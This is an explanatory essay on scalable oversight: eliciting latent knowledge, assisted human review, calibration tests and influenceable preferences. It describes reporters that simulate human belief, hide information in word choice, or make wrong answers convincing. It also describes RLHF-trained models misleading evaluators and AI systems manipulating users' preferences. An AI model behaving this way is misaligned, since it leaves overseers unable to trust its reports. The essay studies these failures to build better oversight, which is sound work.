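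The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates people and adjusts its answers until such patterns disappear. This requires information about where people's beliefs are wrong, for example that X matters more than they think. Getting that information from the predictor could take as much computation as translating honestly, but the reporter might instead use an intermediate model that is only a little better than people's own. If people's model of the world has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model would take one 500-millionth as much computation as a single run of the predictor.

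The weak point in this counterexample is the intermediate model. It will lack much of the predictor's information, and an attack it doesn't understand could leave patterns it can't correct. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth on their own. But they admit that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check may make cheating take much more computation than honesty. In complexity theory, two provers who can't communicate have to agree in advance on a story that covers every question either might face, which in general they can't do even with exponential time. Leike's suggestion of questioning a model in separate conversations could make cheating harder for the same reason.

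The approach they found most exciting looks at why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for explanations that fit. But they had no definition of a "reason" precise enough for a training method to use.

### What the prize proposals added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The center had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, including several that rely on consistency.

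Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of robberies, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, with the time halving at each attempt. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same. But a training method can measure only how much the predictor's internal state has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

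Many entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could encode information for the second AI in its choice of words or in made-up answers to questions that people can't settle. Consistency constraints make this harder, because the made-up answers have to fit together, but they don't constrain details that have no bearing on the other answers. The center's extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether tampering occurred is also unconstrained if people already suspect it but can't confirm it.

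Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter on imaginary situations. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to answer, for example, that the diamond is gone. They then rerun the later steps of the computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The test fails if the reporter always checks one particular spot in the predictor. The smallest change is then to write a message there that amounts to "pretend the diamond is gone". The reporter reads the message, simulates a person answering questions about that situation, and gives answers that pass every consistency test.

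Some entrants suggested training several reporters and selecting those that agree with the rest, which is close to the agreement rule. The Alignment Research Center objects that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will be the majority, and selecting for agreement will pick them.

The proposal most like a series of assistance levels uses evaluators H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful or better informed than the one before. Developers train a model to imitate the first N and hope that it will extend the series to the truth. The center worries that the model will learn to imitate some later evaluator H(M) who still misses some tampering. Labelling each example with its evaluator's number might prevent this, because a model that always imitated H(M) would fail to reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes. But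 if developers then ask for a number far beyond any in the data, the model may treat that number as an accident in the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes up a similar idea, training a language model with oversight of varying quality in the hope of drawing out what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

The center does not think AI assistants solve this problem, because its definition of a human simulator already accounts for their help. The simulator models the end result of a process, such as recursive reward modeling, in which AI helps people train an AI that helps people train another, and so on. The center concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to learn, or might be right about everything, but it knows of no argument that establishes either possibility.

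### A formal proof

The game with the diamond produces informal arguments. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result using causal influence diagrams, which map what causes what, what a model can observe and what earns it a reward. One of their examples is a model that judges whether code is correct. Let Y be the true answer and o what the model observes. An answer y is honest if

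Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ

where Pr stands for the probabilities the model itself assigns. In other words, the honest answer is the model's best guess. An evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues use this more general term because the evaluator need not be human, so it also covers a person with AI help.

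They call a model robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every change in conditions, and prove two theorems about such models:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable models may produce the evaluation simulator.

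The second theorem holds for the same reason as the diamond case. An honest model and a simulator of the engineer both earn the full reward on code that the engineer judges accurately. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see, and training does not use such code.

Friedl and colleagues do not consider a rule that rewards answers for matching confident verdicts at two assistance levels, but such a rule could also serve as an evaluator. The first theorem would then apply if people at both levels are confidently wrong in a predictable way. Purely random mistakes are less harmful, since a model can't learn to predict them and may still do best by giving its honest guess. To guard against mistakes in the labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are sure are wrong, training a critic to point out how a confident judgment might be mistaken,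 and rechecking examples that have an unusually large effect on training.

The title is stronger than what the theorems prove. The second theorem shows only that training "may" produce the simulator, not how likely this is, and it applies only to methods that favour neither model. It doesn't cover methods that favour honest models for some other reason, such as their speed or their inner workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the case of a predictor that has no concept of a diamond, which could make the problem worse.

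### Replies to the argument

The most common reply to this argument is that a possible failure may never happen. Christiano and colleagues largely accept this. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They study the worst case because a method that depends on people keeping up with AI might fail soon after AI overtakes them, leaving little time to find another. A company whose experts can still follow its models' work has good reason to worry more about likely failures than about merely possible ones. The argument matters more for work like OpenAI's 1,147-page proof, if even a committee of physicists with AI help can't decide whether it is correct.

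Whether training produces an honest reporter or one that says what people would believe is an empirical question. Some encouraging evidence suggests that the knowledge an honest reporter needs is present in the model and easy to extract. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on deliberately "quirky" language models, in which simple probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. An honest reporter may therefore be simple to learn, at least for some questions. But researchers knew the correct answers in those experiments, whereas the diamond argument concerns questions whose answers nobody knows. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization test more directly what happens on questions the supervisor cannot answer reliably.

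The reply that most worries the breaker is that simulating people may take too much computation. To answer a question, the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion within people's model of the world. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what happened. This saving may grow as models get larger, so penalising computation time could favour the translator. The counterexample is that the training questions may require only fairly easy reasoning. Harder questions might not help if neither reporter can answer them, as with an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, because someone might find training questions that are easy for the translator but require a great deal of computation from the simulator.

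Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation. The predictor should work out where the diamond is before it produces the final video, so an honest reporter could stop early, while one that simulates what people would believe would have to wait for the video. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered successfully, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although nobody can yet say whether he will steal it. A reporter that only has to work out what people will believe can then answer sooner than an honest one.

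If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful model at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties. They would treat an action as dangerous if even one of these reporters warned of tampering, because a reporter that has done well in training and then gives a warning that no person would have given is probably not simulating people. This works only if developers haven't rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

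## The view that more help should be allowed to overturn less

An AI warning that no person would have given is useful only if people are willing to act on it even when they had felt sure that nothing was wrong. Those who defend confident unaided verdicts would require an explanation of the warning first. Their opponents think the burden of proof should fall on the unaided verdict instead, because a reviewer who has read the critique, searched the documentation and run the tests usually knows more than she did before. Using her first verdict as the standard would mean judging her later verdicts by the one she made with the least information.

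### What reviewers miss on their own

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured how much people miss when they work alone. Labelers read a summary of one aspect of a long passage, such as the setting of a story, and listed every fault they could find. Half of them worked alone, and the others also saw eight critiques by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing an honest job, and from the same person trying to hide a flaw.

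Labelers with help found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found the deliberately hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If the percentages cover the same critiques, invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4, or roughly one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

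The help also lowered the labelers' average rating of the model's summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. A drop is to be expected from a helper that can only criticise, since the model had to produce critiques even when a summary was perfect. The hidden flaws suggest that the unaided ratings were too generous, but they don't show that 4.9 was the right rating. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

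Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested longer chains of help. They had 32 graduates answer Chinese examination questions from scratch, after reading two other people's answers, or after also reading two critiques of those answers. On high-school maths, accuracy across these three conditions rose from 66% to 83% to 91%. Part of this gain came from pooling more people's work, because a majority vote among five people working from scratch reached 82%.

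They then replaced the other people with AI models and chose harder questions. On the harder maths questions, people got 44% right alone and 69% after reading two answers by Qwen2.5-72B, which was right 63% of the time. Adding critiques raised this to 70%, but a further round of critiques lowered it to 66%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 64 questions, in which case the drop is three questions and may be chance. The improvement from 44% to 69% would be 16 questions, which is much less likely to be chance.

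A defender of the agreement rule can point out that people working alone on the harder maths rated their confidence at only 2.2 out of 5, so most of those answers would not have counted under the rule. This is a fair reply, but it means the rule provides little check in the cases where help does the most good.

Help can also replace correct verdicts with wrong ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw the AI's judgment, or its evidence and reasoning, did worse than unaided raters on the claims the AI had got wrong. Raters who saw a debate or a list of search results did no worse on those claims, but they did no better on the claims the AI had got right, so they may have ignored the help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Anyone who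 wants help to overturn unaided verdicts therefore needs a way to tell when it should.

### What a person wants and what a person believes

The case for the unaided verdict was strongest on questions about what people want, but a verdict also depends on what the person thinks happened. In an early experiment, an AI system learned to control a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators were right to want the ball grasped, but they judged from a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp.

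Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the two parts. They describe a piece of AI behavior by its features, such as "the ball is grasped". Let fᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, bᵢ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and wᵢ how much she values it. Then

true value = Σ wᵢfᵢ and verdict = Σ wᵢbᵢ

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and nothing else matters. The evaluator believes there was a grasp (b = 1) when there was none (f = 0), so her verdict is 10 and the true value is 0. Lang and Forré propose to credit her approval to the behavior she believed she saw. Her feedback still teaches the system that grasping is good, but no longer rewards placing a hand in front of the ball.

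This considerably weakens the argument that people are the source of information about human values. People may be the final authority on the weights w but not on the beliefs b. When a critique convinces the pharmacy reviewer that a line rounds small doses down to zero, it changes b, and her new verdict may express her values better than the old one. By contrast, a critique that makes her stop caring about readable code changes w.

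In practice the two are hard to separate, because the same approval could come from an evaluator who wrongly thought the hand had grasped the ball or from one who is happy with a hand near the ball. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if one knows enough about what the evaluator believes, but they admit that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly and suggest using AI models to approximate them.

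### When one view deserves to replace another

Suppose, then, that the disagreement is about a fact. When should the verdict with more help win? Paul Christiano, a co-author of the diamond argument, proposes a condition in *Towards formalizing universality*. One set of beliefs E₁ dominates another set E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ. The symbols mean the following:

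- X is something people want to know, and its value must lie within fixed limits. For the pharmacy change, let X be 1 if the change is safe and 0 if it isn't.
- E₁[X] and E₂[X] are the two estimates of X. Here they are the probabilities of "safe" that the reviewer gives with help (E₁) and alone (E₂).
- Φ is information about the two sets of beliefs, for example that E₁[X] is close to 30% and E₂[X] is close to 90%.
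- E, without a number, stands for the expectations of whoever is deciding which view to trust.

In words, someone who hears both views adopts the better-informed one. If the reviewer said 90% alone and 30% with help, a manager for whom the assisted view dominates expects 30% rather than a number in between, because she thinks the assisted view already accounts for whatever was useful in the unaided one. Christiano also asks that Φ be simple to define and confirmable from a finite number of estimates known to limited precision. This is meant to avoid paradoxes in which X is itself a fact about E₁ or E₂.

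People can check part of this view on cases where they know the answers. Take all the changes that reviewers with help rate as 30% likely to be safe. If about 30% of them are safe regardless of how the reviewers rated them without help, the unaided ratings add no information. But if 45% are safe when the unaided rating was high and only 15% when it was low, the reviewers knew something alone that they lost or ignored once they had help, and a manager should not discard their first ratings.

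A simpler condition would require the better-informed view to be more accurate about everything. Christiano rejects this as unachievable, because even a true fact can move a sensible person in the wrong direction. For example, a reviewer might face 1,000 code changes, 900 of them safe, and give each a 90% chance of being safe. A helper then runs a test that 90% of the unsafe changes and 5% of the safe ones fail. That makes 135 failures, 90 of them unsafe and 45 safe, so the reviewer should lower her estimate for each failed change to 33%. For the 45 safe changes, her new estimate is further from the truth, even though they did fail the test and she reasoned correctly from that.

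### Who decides which view is better informed

Dominance depends on whose expectations E represents. In Christiano's example, AI systems debate before a human judge. If he is the judge, he may trust the outcome over any other view, but if Alice is the judge, he can do so only if he believes that she knows everything he knows. Similarly, a company's engineers may be satisfied that their system serves its users while the users, who have different beliefs, are not. If the pharmacist knows that a supplier has just changed the strength of a tablet and the level 3 models don't have this information, their report doesn't dominate her view, however good it looks to the engineers.

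Whether a view formed with more help should overturn one formed with less also depends on how each view came about. Christiano notes that two computations can give identical answers and still deserve different amounts of trust, for instance if one worked out the answer and the other had it written in beforehand. Counting agreements and disagreements ignores this difference.

Dominance is about trust, so it doesn't guarantee truth. A manager who finds a misleading report completely convincing satisfies the equation. Christiano defends the condition by arguing that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, and that a method that removes those reasons has succeeded, even if something bad could still happen. This defence is less reassuring if training has selected the report for being convincing. Christiano acknowledges this problem and suggests applying the condition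 to the whole process, including the selection.

He calls his larger aim ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property if its answers dominate any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to a given computation, such as a trained neural network, and it uses only slightly more resources than that computation. If people with AI help had this property relative to the predictor in the diamond story, they would learn about any tampering the predictor accounted for, including the attack through the transistors. Christiano doesn't claim that anyone knows how to achieve this. He has no precise account of which beliefs one may "reasonably" attribute to a computation, and he thinks none of the concrete schemes he lists would work without further ideas.

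### A test of direction

A weaker test follows from the condition. Let p be the reviewer's unaided rating and let Φ be the information that E₂[X] is p (strictly, very close to p). If the assisted view dominates,

E[X | E₂[X] = p] = E[E₁[X] | E₂[X] = p]

If her unaided ratings are calibrated, 60% of the items she rates at 60% are correct, and the same holds for every other rating. The left side is then p, so the right side must be p too, which means that help should leave the rating unchanged on average. Any single verdict may change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the first rating, because she should already have adjusted her rating for any change she could predict.

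The 1,000 code changes pass this test. The reviewer lowers 135 of them to 33% and raises the other 865, 855 of which are safe, to just under 99%. The average is still 90%.

Now take 200 items that reviewers rate at 60% before they get help. These ratings might change as follows:

| After help | Average rating | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 120 items at 95%, 80 items at 7.5% | 60% | No predictable direction, although 80 verdicts have reversed |
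| All 200 items at 60% | 60% | No predictable direction, but the help had no effect |
| All 200 items at 75% | 75% | The first ratings were miscalibrated, the help is biased, or both |

Deciding which explanation is right for the bottom row requires knowing how many of the 200 items are correct. If 150 are correct, the first ratings were too low and the help corrected them, but if 120 are correct, the first ratings were fine and the help made people overconfident. Whatever the true share is, at least one of the two averages is off by 7.5 points or more.

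This test suits corrections better than the agreement rule does, because it doesn't penalise a helper for reversing 80 verdicts, as in the top row. It also uses doubtful items, where a biased helper could do a lot of damage without affecting the violation rate.

A company has to record probabilities to run the test, because verdicts alone can mislead. Suppose a reviewer says "safe, 95%" about 100 changes. Any reversal has to go from safe to unsafe, even if the help is perfect. If five of the changes fall to 5%, the other 95 should rise to an average of 99.7%, which keeps the overall average at 95%. If they don't, either the help has made her too pessimistic overall or she was too optimistic to begin with.

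The items should also be a random sample. If managers send only the changes that have already caused complaints for assisted review, the ratings will probably fall, and rightly, because the managers knew something that the first ratings didn't reflect. With changes as large as those in the top row, the average of 200 items varies by chance by about 3 points either way, so a shift from 60% to 75% is clear evidence, but a shift to 63% could be chance.

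The test can catch bias in a known direction, but it can't show whether individual changes were right. A helper that adds or subtracts 20 points at random, with equal probability, passes on average. So does one that always favours one supplier's code and is equally harsh on another's.

### The Martingale Score

Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value is always its current value. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether language models change their minds sensibly as they reason. Let b be the model's belief before reasoning and Δb the change in it. They fitted the line

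Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

over many questions and called the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise and beliefs which start low tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of whatever it thought at the start. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the update for a belief that starts at 80% will on average be 6 points higher than for one that starts at 20%.

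The six models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from forecasting sites, an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and peer review at a machine learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. Because models often report their own confidence inaccurately, a separate model read the reasoning and estimated the tested model's belief at each step.

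With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the opinion forum. These figures are for a single step, so the effect may build up over a long chain of reasoning. Instructing the models to doubt their first opinion made little difference. The average over all experiments was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Debate worked better in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero. But in paper review, all 18 were positive.

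Forecasts were generally less accurate when the score was further from zero. For step-by-step forecasting, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this connection for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

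The models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, so this was not a test of help. Whether human reviewers become entrenched when they read an AI's critique is a separate question, though the same calculation would apply to their ratings. However, people's first ratings contain random error, and a rating that happens to be too high will tend to fall the second time even without help. This pushes the slope below zero and can hide entrenchment. Having reviewers rate the same items twice without help would show how large this effect is.

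The slope also fails to detect the bias in the example of the 200 items. If help adds 15 points to every rating, whether it starts at 20% or 60%, the slope is zero, but the average change of 15 points reveals the problem. If half the ratings instead go from 80% to 83% and the other half from 20% to 17%, the average doesn't change, but the slope is 0.1. The proof by He and colleagues implies that both numbers should be zero, and a company testing its helpers should calculate both.

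### When help changes what people want

All of this requires a fact that the ratings can be right or wrong about. If the reviewer who stopped asking for readable code still has accurate beliefs about the code, she has only changed how much weight she gives its different qualities. It is then unclear which weights an evaluator should use to judge whether the help was good for her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that request and order fast food. It may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later request, and it is even less clear if the assistant has soothed her worries about her health in the meantime because it learned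 in training that this makes her more satisfied.

They write the person's state of mind at time t as θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores what the AI does. The AI's total score is the sum of these rewards over time, and the difficulty is in choosing which θ to use:

- Initial preferences: use θ₀, her state of mind at the start, for every step.
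- Final preferences: use the state of mind she ends up with, including for everything that happened before.
- Uninfluenced preferences: for each step, use the state of mind she would have been in by then if the AI had done nothing. Since nobody can know this for certain, take an average weighted by probability.

They illustrate the problem with the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores −100. Once converted, he loves them, and each further one scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen has a positive total by the third showing, so it converts him. If the system instead uses his final preferences, it should convert him even if it can act only once, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted.

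Initial preferences protect Bob if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a believer, the same standard favors keeping him one, and converting him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because the converted Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is. Initial preferences can also lead people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one.

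Uninfluenced preferences are the most attractive of the three because they leave room for people to change in their own way. But people don't always change for the better on their own, and this standard doesn't count improvements that only the AI could have brought about. That is a serious problem for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The standard also depends on what people would have preferred without the AI, which nobody observes. A company could estimate this from employees who did the same job without AI, if it still has any.

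Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find flaws in all of them. One of their own allows the AI to influence a person only if the person, in every state of mind they might reach, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This would stop a system from converting Bob, but also from talking him out of his beliefs, since as a believer he would object. In many of their examples, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

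Carroll and colleagues don't discuss assistance levels, but their analysis can be applied to them. Treating the unaided verdict as the standard means relying on the reviewer's initial preferences, as long as she gave it before any contact with the helper. If the assisted verdict is the standard, her final preferences decide, and training the helper on assisted approval gives it an incentive to change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary training on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it and the model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. Acting only when both verdicts approve is a milder version of requiring every state of mind to agree, and it will often leave things as they are.

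They also found that the same mathematics can look good or bad depending on the story. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with a healthy habit that Bob resists at first, most people will think the influence was good for him. A company's records of which code the reviewer accepted also can't show whether the influence on the reviewer was good or bad.

A predictable change is a sign of error in beliefs about facts, but not in preferences. Someone who signs up for a course on opera may expect to like opera more by the end, and that may be why she signed up. The test is whether she knew about the change and agreed to it. The reviewer could be asked at the start, "After six months of this you will probably care less about readability. Is that all right?" If the honest answer is no, the later approval should count for less.

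### Reversals that come with an explanation

A defender of the unaided verdict can accept most of this, since the agreement rule can require an explanation for a reversal without forbidding it. A good helper should be able to give that explanation fairly often. For example, the labelers who found hidden flaws with the model's help could go back to the passage and confirm them. In such cases, both sides accept the assisted verdict, and the rule adds only the time it takes to check.

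Only the person whose preferences changed can explain the change. Someone can show the reviewer her old rejections, with the reasons she gave, and ask whether she would still reject the same code and, if not, why. If she can't give a reason and is surprised by how strict she used to be, she probably never decided to change. This isn't proof, because the help may also have shaped her answer today, but it gives her a chance to object.

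The two sides disagree mainly about reversals that nobody can explain in terms the reviewer can follow. Under Christiano's condition, a manager who has good grounds to trust the assisted view should accept it anyway. The defender will ask where those grounds come from, and the best available answer is the helper's record on reversals that people could check. That record is reasonable evidence if the unexplained reversals resemble the explained ones, but they may not, since what makes them impossible to explain could also make the helper more likely to get them wrong.

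It seems sensible to require more explanation for a reversal when a mistake would do more harm. If help changes "safe" to "unsafe", the company can hold back the release while someone investigates, and a false alarm delays it by a few days. If help changes a confident "unsafe" to "safe", and nobody can say what was wrong with the original objection, a mistake could harm patients. A company could act on the first kind of reversal at once and refuse to act on the second without an explanation. It would then have to watch for a helper that raises too many alarms, a one-sided bias that the test of direction can detect.

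## Whether evaluators' confidence marks the cases they get right

A company needs to know how well reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy if it treats a confident "unsafe" differently from a hesitant one, or if it uses the agreement rule with a threshold of 90%. The threshold works if reviewers are right more often when they are more confident. If help makes them more confident without making them right more often, 90% confidence will correspond to different accuracy at the two levels of help.

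### What a threshold selects

Evaluators are calibrated if they are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. A threshold needs something slightly different. Suppose four reviewers each judge 1,000 code changes and get 800 right, but differ in the confidence they state.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Verdicts at 90% or above | Share of those that are wrong |
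|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% on 500 verdicts (475 right), 65% on 500 (325 right) | 500 | 5% |
| Ben | 95% on 500 verdicts (400 right), 65% on 500 (400 right) | 500 | 20% |
| Cleo | 80% on every verdict | 0 | – |
| Dev | 99% where Ana says 95%, 92% where she says 65% | 1,000 | 20% |

Ana and Cleo are both calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate Cleo's correct verdicts from her incorrect ones. Dev is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 95% selects the same 500 verdicts from him as from Ana. A company that knows some of the answers can correct Dev's stated confidence by checking how often he is right at each confidence level. The same correction would not help identify Ben's correct verdicts, because he is equally likely to be wrong whether he feels sure or not.

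AUROC is a common measure of whether evaluators are more confident when they are right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is about 73% for Ana and Dev and 50% for Ben and Cleo, which is no better than chance.

The difference matters for the limit eₖ ≤ e₀ + v on the error rate of assisted verdicts. If unaided reviewers are like Ana, with 5% of their confident verdicts wrong, a violation rate of 5% means that at most 10% of the assisted verdicts are wrong. If they are like Ben, the limit is 25%. (This assumes that their error rates are the same on the jointly confident cases.)

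### Confidence in the first sandwiching experiment

In their 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues recorded participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a long story that they had five minutes to consult. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 others without it.

| | Exam, alone | Exam, with the model | Story, alone | Story, with the model |
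|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Average stated confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Calibration error (points) | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across five confidence levels. On the exam, the model's help raised confidence more than accuracy, and the error doubled. Confidence also rose more than accuracy on the story questions, but people working alone had been far too unsure of their answers, so the help improved calibration.

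Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those, compared with 78% of all 100. The strictest possible confidence threshold would therefore have discarded 16 questions to gain three percentage points of accuracy. One likely reason for this overconfidence is that the vote multiplied the participants' probabilities together as if their opinions were independent, when they had all consulted the same model.

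These numbers come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each task, who did far better alone than the others and better than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which a company judging new code can't do.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data to find out how the participants had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A replication found the same pattern, with 3.6 and 5.8 messages, but the pattern did not appear on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy is more accurate than either the person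 or the model alone as long as they know different things, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more, and the person never catches the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The message counts are fairly weak evidence that participants used this strategy, since people may also send more messages about harder questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, stating a probability before and after a chat with GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

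Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's direct answer. The conversation made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong, but the increase was larger when it was right, so their confidence contained some information about which answers were right. The average change was enough to take someone from 50% confidence to about 69% if the answer was wrong, and to about 82% if it was right.

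Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were right more often when the model was wrong. Their probabilities still had worse Brier scores than the other group's. Recchia and colleagues explain that people in the other group usually deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. A company that picks the form of help with the best calibration may therefore be rewarding deference.

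In 72 conversations, participants got the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

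In the second experiment, which gave people much better conditions, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They stated a probability for each question three times, first on their own, then after reading an answer and argument from GPT-4, and finally after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of AI-generated questions to look into.

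The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Those ten ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two did better than all 106 others. The people who had seen the answers mostly scored close to GPT-4's 75%, as one would expect if they usually accepted them.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a participant may find that one claim in the argument is true and become surer of the conclusion, even though the mistake is in another part of the argument.

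That is plausible, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which the internet is misleading. Testing this would take a larger group of people who research the same questions without seeing an AI's answer first. The study is also limited by its old models and by its suggested research questions, only about 40% of which experts thought would help a non-expert. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues say in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), that their null results apply to these simple methods and reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

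### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model trained on human approval may learn to produce answers that people are wrongly sure about. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training small models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them to mislead anyone. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, which 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge. In the other, the model wrote a program, which ten students had ten minutes to judge. The students could write and run their own tests.

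Training made evaluators approve the outputs more often but hardly made the outputs more correct. The table compares evaluators' judgments before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on judgments of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards based on general chat preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
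| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used all their time both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless.

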